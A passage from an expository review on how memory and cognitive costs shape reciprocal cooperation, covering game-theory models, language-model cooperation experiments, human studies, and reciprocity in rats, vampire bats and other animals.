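| Perfect | 14,296 | 14,310 |
| Fading | 13,777 | 13,788 |

The best model beat its closest rival by only about 10 points, 13,777 against 13,788. The researchers treat a difference of 8 as significant. Both models include fading memory, so this comparison tests only whether group size also has a direct effect. Replacing perfect memory with fading memory improved the score by more than 500 points.

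This doesn't prove that people forgot, because the experiment had no separate memory test. The programs were also designed with a "mood" that cycled about every 22 rounds, so a partner that had been cooperative 11 rounds earlier might now be at its least cooperative. Even someone with a perfect memory would have had good reason to ignore old moves. Showing participants the partner's last move would help separate the two explanations. If they still gave it less weight after a long wait, forgetting could not be the reason.

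Participants cooperated slightly less after a longer wait, according to the coefficient the researchers report. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation, which implies that most of them should have fallen back on cooperation. The 23 participants who defected more often than they cooperated may be part of the reason, since they cooperated less after longer waits, as the model predicts.

Brain scans of some participants are consistent with matching partners to their records becoming harder over time. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region involved in recognising faces, increased as the model's estimate of forgetting rose. But the increase could also have occurred because a face seemed newer after a longer absence.

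### Language models with changing partners

Playing with many partners is different from having to remember them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested newer models than Liu and colleagues did, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, although stronger ones have appeared since. They used the same kinds of games and put the payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. In the main experiments, the prompt covered up to three past rounds. The average scores were:

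| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single game with no history | 0.07 |
| Repeated games with the same co-players | 0.59 |
| New co-players each round, with their past moves | 0.32 |
| New co-players each round, with their past moves and those of their earlier co-players | 0.23 |

The models cooperated much less when co-players changed. Forgetting doesn't explain the difference, because the prompt supplied the relevant record every time, so the models didn't have to recall anything or match records to individuals. Changing co-players tests indirect reciprocity, and the models often failed to reward co-players for having helped others. They cooperated less with a player that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no history yet.

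In the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed co-player, cooperation did not differ whether players saw two, three or four past rounds. This fits Liu and colleagues' results for most models in that game, but it doesn't show whether newer models would cooperate less if they saw 80 past rounds.

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. With fixed co-players, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99. Selection can therefore favour cooperation among these models even with a short record, although the calculation changes only how common each model is and keeps memory length fixed.

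In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, on a two-dimensional plane. Each copy had a randomly assigned personality, played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours, and could move towards or away from them. The prompt showed what each neighbour was currently doing and a separate record of up to three past encounters with that neighbour.

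| Past encounters shown per neighbour | Cooperation | Average number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 17.6 |
| 1 | 26% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8% | 2.5 |

Cooperation among the copies was highest without a record, whereas among the students in the Beijing experiment it was lowest without one. Unlike the students, the copies could see their neighbours' current moves and choose whom to stay near, so they had some protection against defectors even without a record.

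The experiment varied the length of the record, which also changed the number of partners. Copies with longer records defected more and spread out, so they ended up with far fewer neighbours to track. The payoffs favoured spreading out, because two neighbours who both defected each lost points, while a copy with no neighbours lost nothing. Having too many partners therefore can't explain the collapse of cooperation.

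Cooperation mostly survived longer records when Hishiki and colleagues left out the personalities. The written reasoning of the copies with personalities became more negative as their records grew, and Hishiki and colleagues conclude that the effect of a record depends on how the model interprets it.

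## Cheaper ways to keep track of partners

Reciprocators can remember less by storing a running count instead of every round, or by spending most of their time with a few partners. They can also do less work at each meeting. For example, a bat deciding whether to feed a roost-mate might check on a trusted partner only occasionally, follow a habit instead of working out whether the favour will be returned, or go by how the roost-mate treated other bats.

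### Checking less often

Finding out whether a partner cooperated can take time, as when a buyer has to test whether goods are genuine. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) uses chatbots and online shops as examples, but models this effort in an ordinary repeated donation game. A player loses a monitoring cost ε from its payoff whenever it checks its partner's move. TFT incurs this cost in every round, while AllC and AllD never do.

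They added a strategy called trust-based cooperation, or TUC:

1. It starts as TFT, pays to check every round, and counts its partner's cooperative moves minus its defections.
2. When the count reaches a threshold θ, it begins to trust the partner. From then on it cooperates without looking, except that in each round it checks with probability p.
3. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to TFT for the rest of the relationship.

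Suppose b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.25, θ = 3 and p = 0.25, and a relationship lasts 50 rounds. Two TFT players earn 50 points each from cooperation and spend 12.5 on checking, which leaves 37.5. Two TUC players each spend 0.75 on the first three rounds and an average of 2.9 on the other 47, which leaves 46.3. The total payoffs against two kinds of partner are:

| Player's strategy | Partner plays TUC | Partner plays AllD |
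|---|---|---|
| TUC | 46.3 | −13.5 |
| TFT | 37.5 | −13.5 |
| AllC | 50 | −50 |
| AllD | 2 | 0 |

TUC does as well as TFT against defectors and much better with cooperators. When nobody defects, AllC still earns more than either, but it beats TUC by only 3.7 points, compared with 12.5 for TFT. TFT does better than AllC only if defectors make up more than about 26 percent of the population, whereas for TUC the threshold is about 9 percent. Trust therefore slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation but doesn't stop it.

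Most of the 13.5 points that TFT and TUC lose to AllD come from checking a partner who has always defected. A player who stopped checking after the first defection and defected from then on would lose only 1.25 points. Part of the apparent burden of reciprocity in this model therefore comes from TFT's unnecessary checking.

Trust can also be exploited by trust-based defection, or TUD, which cooperates until its partner trusts it and then defects for good. A TUC player who checks a quarter of the time takes four rounds on average to notice. By then TUD has gained 8 points, for a total of about 10.3. That is far less than the 46.3 that TUC players earn from each other, so TUD can't invade them. By the payoff formulas in the paper, TUD can invade once TUC players check fewer than about 3.5 percent of rounds, because it then earns more than they do. The checks must also be unpredictable, because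 a partner who knew that they came every fourth round could safely defect in the other three.

Han and colleagues simulated populations of 100 with these five strategies. TUC was the most common when ε, the cost of checking, was between 0 and about 0.3. Above that, AllD was the most common, but there was still more cooperation than in populations without the two trust strategies, even when ε was nearly as high as the cost of cooperating. The trust strategies reduced cooperation only when ε was low and TUC players seldom checked. TUD players then exploited them, whereas TFT players would have been careful enough to avoid this.

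TUD also took over in relationships of 20 rounds when the stakes were a thousand times higher. Han and colleagues explain that a short relationship then cannot make up for the gain from one betrayal. But multiplying every payoff by a thousand also makes learners in this model almost always copy the higher earner, so a few trusting players have little chance of spreading by luck. This effect may have contributed to the result as much as the higher stakes did.

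*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to other games. TUC was common in all of them, but it raised cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect was strong, as in the prisoner's dilemma. It made no such difference in stag hunts, where a player does best by cooperating with a cooperator but loses by cooperating alone. Nobody gains by cheating an AllC player there, so once cooperation is established, AllC players can keep it going without checking anything.

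Trust is more useful when players make mistakes, because a player who doesn't see a mistake doesn't retaliate against it. Suppose a partner always means to cooperate but accidentally defects in 2 percent of rounds. Over the 47 rounds after trust begins, a TUC player who checks a quarter of the time has a 79 percent chance of never seeing a mistake, compared with 39 percent for a TFT player. Perret and colleagues found that the trust strategies increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma most at error rates of 2 to 3 percent. With errors, they also increased cooperation in stag hunts. Reducing the checks from 25 to 4 percent of rounds increased cooperation further in stag hunts and snowdrift games but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma, where TUD has more to gain.

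Both papers use fixed thresholds and checking rates, so it isn't clear that evolution would produce useful ones. TUC also never regains lost trust, so a mistake it notices does lasting harm. On the other hand, TUD is given the exact point at which its partner will start to trust it, which a real cheat would have to guess.

Perret and colleagues cite a trust game experiment that gives some evidence that people behave this way. When investors had to pay to learn what the other player had done, they checked less, especially in later rounds. The decline over rounds could reflect growing trust, but investors may also have realized that information is less useful when few rounds remain.

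Checking less often saves attention but not memory. A TUC player has to store a count for each partner and whether it trusts that partner, so it needs more states than TFT does. Han and colleagues include the effort of remembering in ε, and so assume that a player can stop making that effort in any round. That assumption is reasonable for the time spent inspecting a purchase, but less so for the upkeep of brain tissue.

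### Thinking less often

A player may also save the effort of working out what kind of situation it is in. The psychologists Adam Bear and David Rand proposed a model of this in 2016, and *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) describes it in full. A fraction s of interactions are endlessly repeated games, in which TFT does best with another TFT player. The rest are anonymous games played once, in which defecting always earns more. Each player has an intuitive response, either TFT or AllD, that it uses without knowing which kind of game it faces. It can instead deliberate, which means finding out which game it is in and choosing accordingly. Deliberating lowers its payoff by an amount that varies at random between 0 and 1 from one interaction to the next, and each player has a maximum loss that it will accept.

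Consider a player who cooperates by habit. Deliberation changes its behaviour only in one-shot games, where it saves c by defecting. These games occur with probability 1 − s, so deliberating is worthwhile when it costs less than

c(1 − s).

With b = 4, c = 1 and half of all games repeated, the player deliberates whenever the cost of deliberating is below 0.5, which is half the time. It therefore cooperates in every repeated game and half of the one-shot games, or 75 percent of all games. Two such players each earn an average of 2.125 per interaction, net of deliberation costs. If deliberation had no cost, they would cooperate only in repeated games and earn 1.5. In this model, a processing cost increases cooperation and leaves everyone better off because it stops players from identifying every opportunity to cheat.

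Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, found that habitual cooperation with occasional deliberation is an equilibrium when s exceeds c/b, which is 0.25 here. Habitual defection is always an equilibrium too, but they found that selection favours the cooperative strategy over it from about s = 0.3.

In the 2016 model, selection never favours the opposite type, which defects by habit but deliberates in order to cooperate in repeated games. Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen showed in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) that this result depends on assuming that the payoff lost by deliberating is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose a fifth of games are repeated, with b = 4 and c = 1. If all other players deliberate, deliberating gains a habitual defector an average of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6,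 so it will deliberate when the loss is at most 0.6. But with losses spread evenly, players who all use this limit deliberate only 60 percent of the time. A player who deliberates then often meets a partner who defects without deliberating, so the expected gain drops to 0.36. This lowers the limit again, and so on until nobody deliberates.

If deliberation usually costs about 0.2, the limit doesn't keep falling. Almost everyone still deliberates with a limit of 0.6, so the gain stays near 0.6. These players cooperate in nearly all repeated games, although such games are too rare here for habitual cooperation to be an equilibrium. If deliberation usually cost 0.7, they would fall back on defecting every time. Whether the cost of deliberation helps or harms cooperation therefore depends on what players do when they don't deliberate.

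In an earlier seminar abstract (*PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam*), Jagau and van Veelen (2016) add that players can sometimes avoid deliberating by waiting. For example, they could defect at first and start cooperating once they reach a second round and know the game is repeated. They lose the gains from cooperating in the first round, as Showoff players do, but they don't have to work anything out.

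Deliberation can also give the wrong answer. If it identifies the game correctly only 90 percent of the time, a habitual cooperator who deliberates risks defecting against a partner with whom cooperation would have earned more, and losing b − c. Bear and colleagues calculate that, when half of all games are repeated, this risk lowers the most payoff the cooperator should give up to deliberate from 0.5 to about 0.3. Once three quarters of games are repeated, it shouldn't deliberate even if doing so takes nothing from its payoff. Bear and colleagues also gave intuition some ability to tell the games apart. When repeated games were common enough, selection still favoured players who ignored these cues and cooperated in both kinds of game. Simple behaviour can therefore evolve because it earns more, as well as because an animal is incapable of anything better.

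It is unclear how the number of partners affects cooperation. Mosleh and Rand studied players on a network who copied successful neighbours, and found that habitual cooperation spread more easily when each player had few neighbours, because cooperators ended up next to each other. *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023) reports the reverse for players who learn from their own payoffs instead of copying.

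Mosleh and Rand cite a meta-analysis in which people who relied on intuition cooperated more in one-shot games than people who deliberated. A large replication later cast doubt on the effect of time pressure, but Mosleh and Rand point out that 66 percent of the participants under pressure answered too late, and that a newer study avoided this problem and found the effect. Rand helped to develop the theory, so a neutral reader might want more evidence.

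Even if the theory is right, it addresses only the cost of deciding whether reciprocity is worthwhile. A player who follows TFT, the habit in the model, still has to know what its partner did last time, and the model assigns no cost to keeping track of this.

### Relying on other people's experience

A player can avoid learning about each partner the hard way if others pass on what they know. Suppose players meet only once, so that direct reciprocity is impossible, and help everyone except those they have heard are defectors. If the chance of having heard about a partner is h, a lone defector receives help with probability 1 − h and earns b(1 − h) per meeting, while the others earn b − c. Cooperation is stable when

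h > c/b.

This is TFT's condition with h in place of δ, so hearing about a partner can take the place of meeting it again.

Gossip is much less useful in long relationships. A TFT player with a perfect memory loses c only once to each defector. If a tenth of its partners are defectors and c = 1, perfectly accurate gossip would save it 0.1 points per relationship on average, compared with the 20 points it earns from ten rounds of mutual cooperation. Gossip becomes more valuable if the player forgets, because a forgotten defector can exploit the player again.

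Hižak, Gotal Dmitrović and Čubrilo (2018), in *The role of memory in transition from direct to indirect reciprocity*, simulated players who wander around and play a round of the prisoner's dilemma when they meet. Half of them always defect. The others cooperate with anyone who isn't on their list of known defectors. The list has a maximum length, and its owner eventually forgets each entry. At every meeting, the owner also loses a small amount for each place on the list, filled or not.

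Players with a short list kept being cheated by people they had no room to record, while maintaining a long list reduced their payoffs too much. With the best list length for each group size, reciprocators still took steeply longer to catch up with the defectors' payoffs as groups grew. Hižak and colleagues estimate that in groups of more than about 160 players, reciprocators would never catch up.

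They then let reciprocators combine their lists whenever they met, so that a defector on either list went onto both. These players caught up about four times faster than the others in small groups and forty times faster in large ones, although the penalty for each place on their lists was 60 percent higher.

The limit of 160 is close to the size of human social networks, and Hižak and colleagues relate their results to the finding that primates with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, live in larger groups. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the limit is extrapolated from groups of 40 to 140 and depends on the chosen cost and rate of forgetting. The best list length also grew with group size, as expected when half of every group are defectors whom players need to list. Because players don't reproduce in the simulation, it compares payoffs but doesn't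 show which strategy would take over.

Gossip didn't save these players any memory either, because they still had to recognise each defector and keep it on a list. But they could learn who the defectors were without being cheated first. The rule for combining lists is safe only because every entry is true. A false accusation would spread to everyone who met the accuser and stay on their lists until they forgot it.

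Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated competition between direct and indirect reciprocity on random networks of 240 players with about 24 contacts each. Players adopted the strategy of whichever contact was earning the most. One indirect strategy, connected reciprocity, copies what the partner last did to a shared contact. Another, unconnected reciprocity, copies what the partner last did to any of the partner's contacts.

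When TFT players remembered everything, they took over in almost every run, even in large populations, but if their recall was at all imperfect, connected reciprocity took the lead. Information from mutual contacts worked better because all three players interact with one another, so someone who mistreats one of them soon suffers for it, whereas defecting against a stranger's informant is less risky.

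This is good evidence that forgetting, and not group size alone, can make reputation the better option, but it doesn't show that reputation restores the cooperation lost to forgetting. Once TFT players' memory became imperfect, runs ended either with cooperation in about half of all moves or with everyone defecting. The comparison also favours the indirect strategies, because only TFT players forget. Players using connected reciprocity always know what the partner last did to the mutual contact, without having to see it, hear about it or remember it. Righi and Takács acknowledge that deception might overturn such results.

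### What it takes to produce a reputation

A player with 150 acquaintances needs 150 bits to store a good or bad label for each, the same number TFT needs. The labels replace much more information, since a record of how each member of a group of 150 last treated every other member would take 22,350 bits. But somebody has to see what people do, judge whether it makes them good or bad, and tell others.

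The judging is harder than it sounds. Under image scoring, the simplest rule, people who help are good and people who refuse are bad. If Ann refuses to help a known cheat, she becomes bad herself, Ben becomes bad by refusing Ann, and the damage spreads much as it does between two TFT players after a mistake. More complex rules also consider whom the person helped or refused:

| Rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person | Complexity |
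|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | 1 |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | 2 |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | 4 |

The last column counts the conditions in the shortest logical statement of when somebody counts as good, a measure used in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2018). Simple standing needs two conditions ("helped, or the other person was bad"), and stern judging needs four ("helped and the other was good, or refused and the other was bad").

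One study tested all 65,536 rules that can also take account of the reputation of the person being judged and the recipient's previous reputation, in populations of 50 with b = 5 and c = 1. Stern judging produced cooperation in more than 90 percent of interactions, and no rule with more conditions did better. Simple standing no longer sustained high cooperation once players could choose from the full range of strategies. One difference is that AllC players always keep a good reputation under simple standing, but get a bad one under stern judging when they help a bad person. Stern judging thus gives reciprocators some protection against the unconditional cooperators who tend to replace TFT.

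Santos and colleagues conclude that cooperation through reputation requires little cognitive ability. The result held when they reduced players' payoffs for the complexity of the rule they used to decide whom to help, but there was no such penalty for judging others. A bystander watched each interaction and gave the donor a reputation, which everybody then accepted.

Without that shared reputation, stern judging can fail completely. It died out in all of Righi and Takács's simulations, where players had to judge for themselves who was good from their contacts' recent moves. Two players with different information can disagree about whether a third is good, and then each sees the other's justified refusal as an offence. So four conditions may be easy to apply, but only if the community has already agreed on everyone's reputation.

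Missing information also makes the rules more complex. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) adds "unknown" as a third possible reputation, so the rule for judging and the rule for helping must both cover it. A judge who considers the act and the recipient's reputation then has six cases instead of four.

Reputations also depend on someone reporting what happened. *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos) models interactions in which the recipient can give up some payoff to make the donor's action public. Everyone benefits from these reports, but each player would rather leave the reporting to others. Reporting can persist if donors anticipate who will report and treat those players better. If receiving help is worth b = 3 and reporting lowers a player's payoff by 0.3, being known as someone who reports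 must raise that player's chance of receiving help by at least 10 percentage points. In this model, only stern judging and simple standing sustained cooperation, and only when reporting lowered payoffs slightly and donors were good at anticipating reports. Donors therefore need two facts about a partner, its reputation and whether it reports, while TFT needs one.

Reports may also be false. Perret and colleagues give the example of online reviews, which can take a long time to verify. A player could apply the trust strategy here and check only some of a reliable source's reports, but it would then have to record each source's reliability as well as the reputations.

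Finally, if using reputations has any cost, it carries the same risk as using TFT. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) analyses players who help those with a good reputation and punish, at a cost to themselves, those with a bad one. This more complex behaviour costs them an extra d per round. While there are defectors, AllC players help them and are punished for it. Once the defectors are gone, AllC players are no longer punished and earn b − c, while players who still use reputations earn b − c − d.

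## Whether animals reciprocate without keeping accounts

A player who can rely on reputations doesn't have to learn about each partner at first hand, but somebody still has to keep a record of who did what. Many biologists think that animals reciprocate with much less, such as a rough feeling about each partner or a memory of how their last meeting went, whoever it was with. If so, a species with a poor memory for favours could still reciprocate.

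### Five kinds of reciprocity

Stevens and Duque distinguish several kinds of reciprocity, which differ in what the animal has to remember:

| Kind | What the animal does | What it must store |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated reciprocity | Repays each partner according to what that partner gave | Who helped, how often and how much |
| Attitudinal reciprocity | Helps a partner if their last meeting went well | One good or bad tag per partner |
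| Emotional bookkeeping | Helps the partners it likes | One lasting feeling per partner |
| Symmetry-based reciprocity | Helps those it spends time with | Nothing about past help |
| Generalised reciprocity | Helps anyone after anyone has helped it | Its own last experience |

An animal with 150 partners needs 150 tags for attitudinal reciprocity but only one for generalised reciprocity. With attitudinal reciprocity or emotional bookkeeping, the animal doesn't have to remember most of the details of past exchanges, but it still has to recognise each partner and match it to the right tag or feeling.

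Storing the tags shouldn't be difficult. Schweinfurth and Call cite experiments in which pigeons learned 800 to 1,200 associations and baboons learned at least 3,500 after long training. However, a tag that reflects a partner's last act may have to change after every meeting, and people in the recall experiments had trouble with this kind of updating.

Emotional bookkeeping is less sensitive to forgetting. Suppose an animal's feeling about a partner is a running total of favours minus refusals. If it forgets one of 20 favours, the total is still 19 and it goes on helping. But an animal with a total of 20 would also put up with 20 refusals before the total fell to zero, whereas a tit-for-tat player would stop helping after one. A long friendship therefore protects against memory errors but gives a partner that starts cheating more time to exploit the animal.

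Symmetry-based reciprocity can look like the other kinds, but the animals are not responding to help they received. If two bats roost together, each will often be nearby when the other is hungry, so each may feed the other more than it feeds the rest of the colony. If one bat stopped, the other would still feed it. Schweinfurth and Call leave this kind out of their own list because they consider it a by-product of some other feature of the relationship.

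### Rats that help after being helped

Rutte and Taborsky (2007), in *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, tested whether help from strangers makes a rat more helpful to another stranger. Two rats sat on either side of a wire mesh. One could pull a stick to bring in a tray with an oat flake on it, but only the other could reach the flake. Each of 19 female rats went through two conditions:

1. On five successive days, the rat met one of three strangers, which pulled the tray for it eight times.
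2. On another five days, it met one of three different strangers, which had no training and faced a blocked tray. The experimenters gave the rat its eight flakes after the stranger had left, so it received the same amount of food.
3. The day after each of these five-day periods, the rat had seven minutes in which it could pull for a new stranger.

The rats pulled a median of 0.86 times a minute after other rats had helped them and 0.71 times otherwise, a difference of 21 percent. Over seven minutes, this comes to about six flakes instead of five. They pulled about two times in seven minutes when they were alone in the cage, so most of their help didn't depend on how other rats had treated them.

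The difference may be small partly because pulling took little effort. Schneeberger, Dietz and Taborsky (2012), in *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor*, found that the difficulty of pulling the tray affected how strongly 14 rats favoured cooperators over defectors.

Rats help a partner even more if that partner has helped them before. Rutte and Taborsky report that in a follow-up, rats were 50.7 percent more likely to help such a partner than they were to help a stranger after other strangers had helped them. Schweinfurth and Call describe the difference as over 20 percent more food. Rats therefore seem to use what they remember about a particular partner when they have met it before.

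Male rats don't seem to use generalised reciprocity. According to *Assessment of help value affects reciprocation in Norway rats*, they help partners that helped them, but don't become more helpful to strangers after receiving help. This counts against the idea that animals fall back on generalised reciprocity because it takes the least memory, since males evidently follow the more demanding rule without using the simpler one.

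Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2021), in *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, asked whether female rats would switch to the generalised rule when they had several partners to remember. Each of 24 females met four strangers, one a day for seven minutes. In one condition, the first three gave her food and the fourth didn't, and in the other, only the fourth did. On the fifth day, she could feed one of the four.

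Twenty-one of the 24 rats gave more to the partner that had helped them. In the paper's statistical model, past helpers received about 2.7 times as much food as past defectors, whether the rats had met them one day earlier or four. The rats first fed a past helper after a median of 7 seconds, and a past defector after 107 seconds. The last partner's behaviour had no significant effect on how the rats treated the others, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as small as the 21 percent in the earlier experiment.

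This is good evidence that some animals can keep a record of several partners for days, but the subjects may instead have responded to how lively their partner was on the day of the test. Kettler and colleagues chose the rats that had pulled most in training as helpers and those that had pulled least as defectors. An experiment could check this by using the same rats as helpers for some subjects and, with a blocked tray, as defectors for others. Rutte and Taborsky avoided the problem by giving each subject the same test partner in both conditions.

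Schweinfurth and Call wrote in 2019 that rats don't match the amount of help they receive, but Kettler and colleagues found that rats gave more to helpers that had given them more, with a correlation of 0.49. A rat could do this without counting if it formed a stronger attitude towards a partner that gave it more food. Schweinfurth and Call describe a similar case in which rats gave more oat flakes to partners that had provided banana, which rats like, than to partners that had provided carrot.

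When a partner has sometimes helped and sometimes refused, rats seem to respond to what it did at their latest meeting. Schweinfurth and Call found only one study that had tested this in any animal. They conclude that rats reciprocate through attitudes and don't form lasting bonds, even after living together for more than a year and a half.

*The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* reports that critics object to the food experiments' artificial design and use of training. In Rutte and Taborsky's experiment, each rat had spent eight weeks taking turns with a littermate, including 35 sessions in each role, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn that help is followed by help. The review's response is that rats also reciprocate grooming, which needs no training. This makes it less likely that the experimenters taught rats to reciprocate, but the evidence that rats reciprocate even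 after meeting several other partners still comes from the feeding task.

### Vampire bats and their long friendships

A vampire bat can die after two or three days without blood, so a meal from a roost-mate is very valuable. For *Food sharing in vampire bats*, Carter and Wilkinson (2013) fasted 20 captive bats one at a time over two years and recorded which others fed them. All the bats had lived in one cage for several years, so differences in how often pairs roosted together could hardly explain who fed whom.

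The fasts led to 204 donations. How much one bat gave another depended more on how much it had received from that bat than on any other factor in the analysis, and kinship had no clear effect of its own. According to Carter and Wilkinson, 64 percent of the pairs that shared food were unrelated, close to the 67 percent expected if bats ignored kinship.

The bats did not seem to follow tit-for-tat. In their review *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?*, Carter and Wilkinson (2013) explain that a partner's average help over the whole study predicted donations better than its recent help did. The correlation between one donation and the partner's most recent one was only 0.28, even after they adjusted for the total food the hungry bat received. A hungry bat also received food from four others on average, so an isolated pair taking turns is a poor model of the bats' food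 sharing.

Schweinfurth and Call interpret this as emotional bookkeeping. The bats mostly feed those they have social bonds with, and these bonds can last more than ten years. The amounts of blood and grooming they give are linked to oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding.

But a long-run correlation doesn't show that one bat's help causes the other's. If two bats like each other, each may feed the other without tracking what it gets back. Carter and Wilkinson acknowledged that demonstrating reciprocity would require testing how bats respond when a partner stops reciprocating.

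The evidence from wild bats is weaker. In Wilkinson's original field study in Costa Rica, 70 percent of 110 observed donations were from mothers to their pups. Among 21 other donations for which he knew the bats' kinship and roosting habits, only one was between non-kin. Carter and Wilkinson also ran 48 fasting trials with four groups of wild-caught bats that had little or no known history together. Some bats begged, but none shared food. Sharing may require a long-standing bond, though stress from capture might also explain the result.

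Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020), in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, later introduced unfamiliar females to each other to observe how such bonds form. The bats began by grooming each other, which requires little of the groomer, and did so increasingly often before one first gave the other food. New food-sharing relationships were rare, but they formed in a reciprocal pattern. This progression resembles the trust-based strategies described earlier, in which a player watches a partner closely at first and later checks only occasionally. The progression is better evidence of reciprocity than a correlation between old companions, although two bats that liked each other might also groom more and then share food.

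*Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* reports an experiment in which researchers fasted 14 females before, during and after a period when they kept each female's past donors from feeding her. According to Schweinfurth and Call, females that associated with more unrelated roost-mates received more food when their main partner was absent. Helping non-relatives may therefore be a form of insurance. This gives a bat a reason to maintain several friendships, but the finding doesn't show whether she would end one with a bat that never helped her.

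### Monkeys, jays and the problem of testing

Brown capuchin monkeys seem to use both attitudes and bonds. Schweinfurth and Call describe a study in which monkeys tested in pairs repaid recent favours. When the same monkeys could choose between two companions, however, they favoured the one they had a bond with over the one that had just given them food. Researchers who test a species only in pairs may therefore miss how it reciprocates in a group.

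There is little evidence that any animal uses calculated reciprocity. As of 2019, Schweinfurth and Call knew of only one convincing case, a pair of orang-utans. They also point out that the capuchins that failed tests of calculated reciprocity had not passed the check that they understood the task. We therefore can't tell from their failure whether they lacked the necessary memory.

Impatience can limit cooperation even when memory is good enough. Stevens and Duque describe an experiment in which researchers made blue jays more patient, and the birds then cooperated reliably with a partner that reciprocated. If only their patience changed, the jays could already remember and process enough to cooperate. This supports Stevens and Hauser's view that psychology limits reciprocity, but not the narrower claim that memory does.

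### Why the simplest rule needs small groups

An animal that uses generalised reciprocity doesn't have to recognise other individuals. In *Evolution of cooperation by generalized reciprocity*, Pfeiffer, Rutte and colleagues (2005) showed that cooperation can emerge and persist in small groups when players base each decision only on their last encounter, whoever it was with.

The rule's weakness is that players can't withhold help from defectors in particular. A favour passes from one reciprocator to the next until it reaches a defector, who keeps the benefit and helps nobody. The original helper gains only if the favour comes back before this happens. If r is the chance that it does, helping is worthwhile when

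r > c/b.

This condition follows from the model in *The Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity on Social Interaction Networks* (van Doorn and Taborsky, 2011). It is the same as TFT's condition, except that r, the chance that a favour comes back to the helper, replaces δ, the chance of meeting the same partner again.

To see why group size matters, suppose that each favour goes to a random member of a group of N, and that d of the helper's N − 1 companions are defectors. The favour has to go to a reciprocator first, and then return to the helper before it reaches any of the d defectors. The chance of this is

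r = (N − 1 − d)/((N − 1)(d + 1)).

With b = 3 and c = 1, helping is worthwhile only if r is above one third. With one defector, r is 0.375 in a group of five and 0.49 in a group of fifty, so helping is worthwhile in both. With two defectors, r is below one third however large the group is. A large group therefore has to be almost free of defectors, since one defector is a fifth of a group of five but only 2 percent of a group of fifty. Favours also take longer to return in a large group, even without defectors. The average is five acts of help in a group of five and fifty in a group of fifty, and the group may break up before then.

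Reciprocators can succeed at a lower frequency when animals interact with only a few companions. Van Doorn and Taborsky applied their model to a network of 62 bottlenose dolphins with about five preferred companions each. When b was five times c, reciprocators did better than defectors once they made up 71 percent of the population. By the formula above, the threshold would be about 94 percent if all 62 were equally likely to meet. But 71 percent is still a large share, and the simulated populations could reach it only through mutation and chance. The network also shows only which dolphins keep company, not which ones help each other.

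Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, calculated how much defection reciprocators can forgive before it becomes profitable to defect against them. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 0.9 chance that any given pair will meet again, their formulas give these limits:

| Group size | Direct reciprocity | Generalised reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 63% |
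| 5 | 63% | 31% |
| 50 | 63% | 4% |

In a pair, the last partner is always the current one, so direct and generalised reciprocity are the same. In larger groups, someone who forgives a defection under generalised reciprocity may be helping a player who had nothing to do with it. In simulations with 50 players, very long games, b = 5 and c = 1, direct reciprocity led to cooperation 95.5 percent of the time, while generalised reciprocity led to almost none.

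Generalised reciprocity can also undermine direct reciprocity, as AllC undermines TFT. It spreads by chance while everyone cooperates, and then leaves the population open to defectors. Pal and colleagues found this pattern in simulations where players rarely tried new strategies, whereas moderate experimentation favoured direct reciprocity. Their model puts no cost on memory, but they suggest that such a cost would make defection even more likely, because it would give generalised reciprocators an advantage while everyone cooperates.

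Remembering a little more than the last encounter may help cooperation evolve. According to *Cooperation among non-relatives evolves by state-dependent generalized reciprocity*, cooperation can evolve even in large groups if each individual has an internal state that changes with every encounter and determines whether it helps others. An animal would need only one such state, perhaps something like a mood, however many partners it had.

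### How much of the dispute is about definitions

Stevens and Hauser argue that reciprocity is rare because most animals lack the memory, patience or numerical skill for it. Schweinfurth and Call argue that it may be widespread because most kinds of reciprocity need much less of these abilities. Some of this disagreement is only about definitions. Stevens and Duque give TFT as an example of calculated reciprocity because the player responds to a particular act by a particular partner. Schweinfurth and Call would call the same behaviour attitudinal because the player only needs a good or bad tag from the last meeting. The rats that answered each partner according to its last act are therefore calculating under the first definition but not the second.

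The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Schweinfurth and Call accept that calculated reciprocity is demanding and may be beyond most species. Stevens and Duque accept that general impressions of a partner suit real memories better than a list of its actions, and that generalised reciprocity doesn't require an animal to remember what any one partner did.

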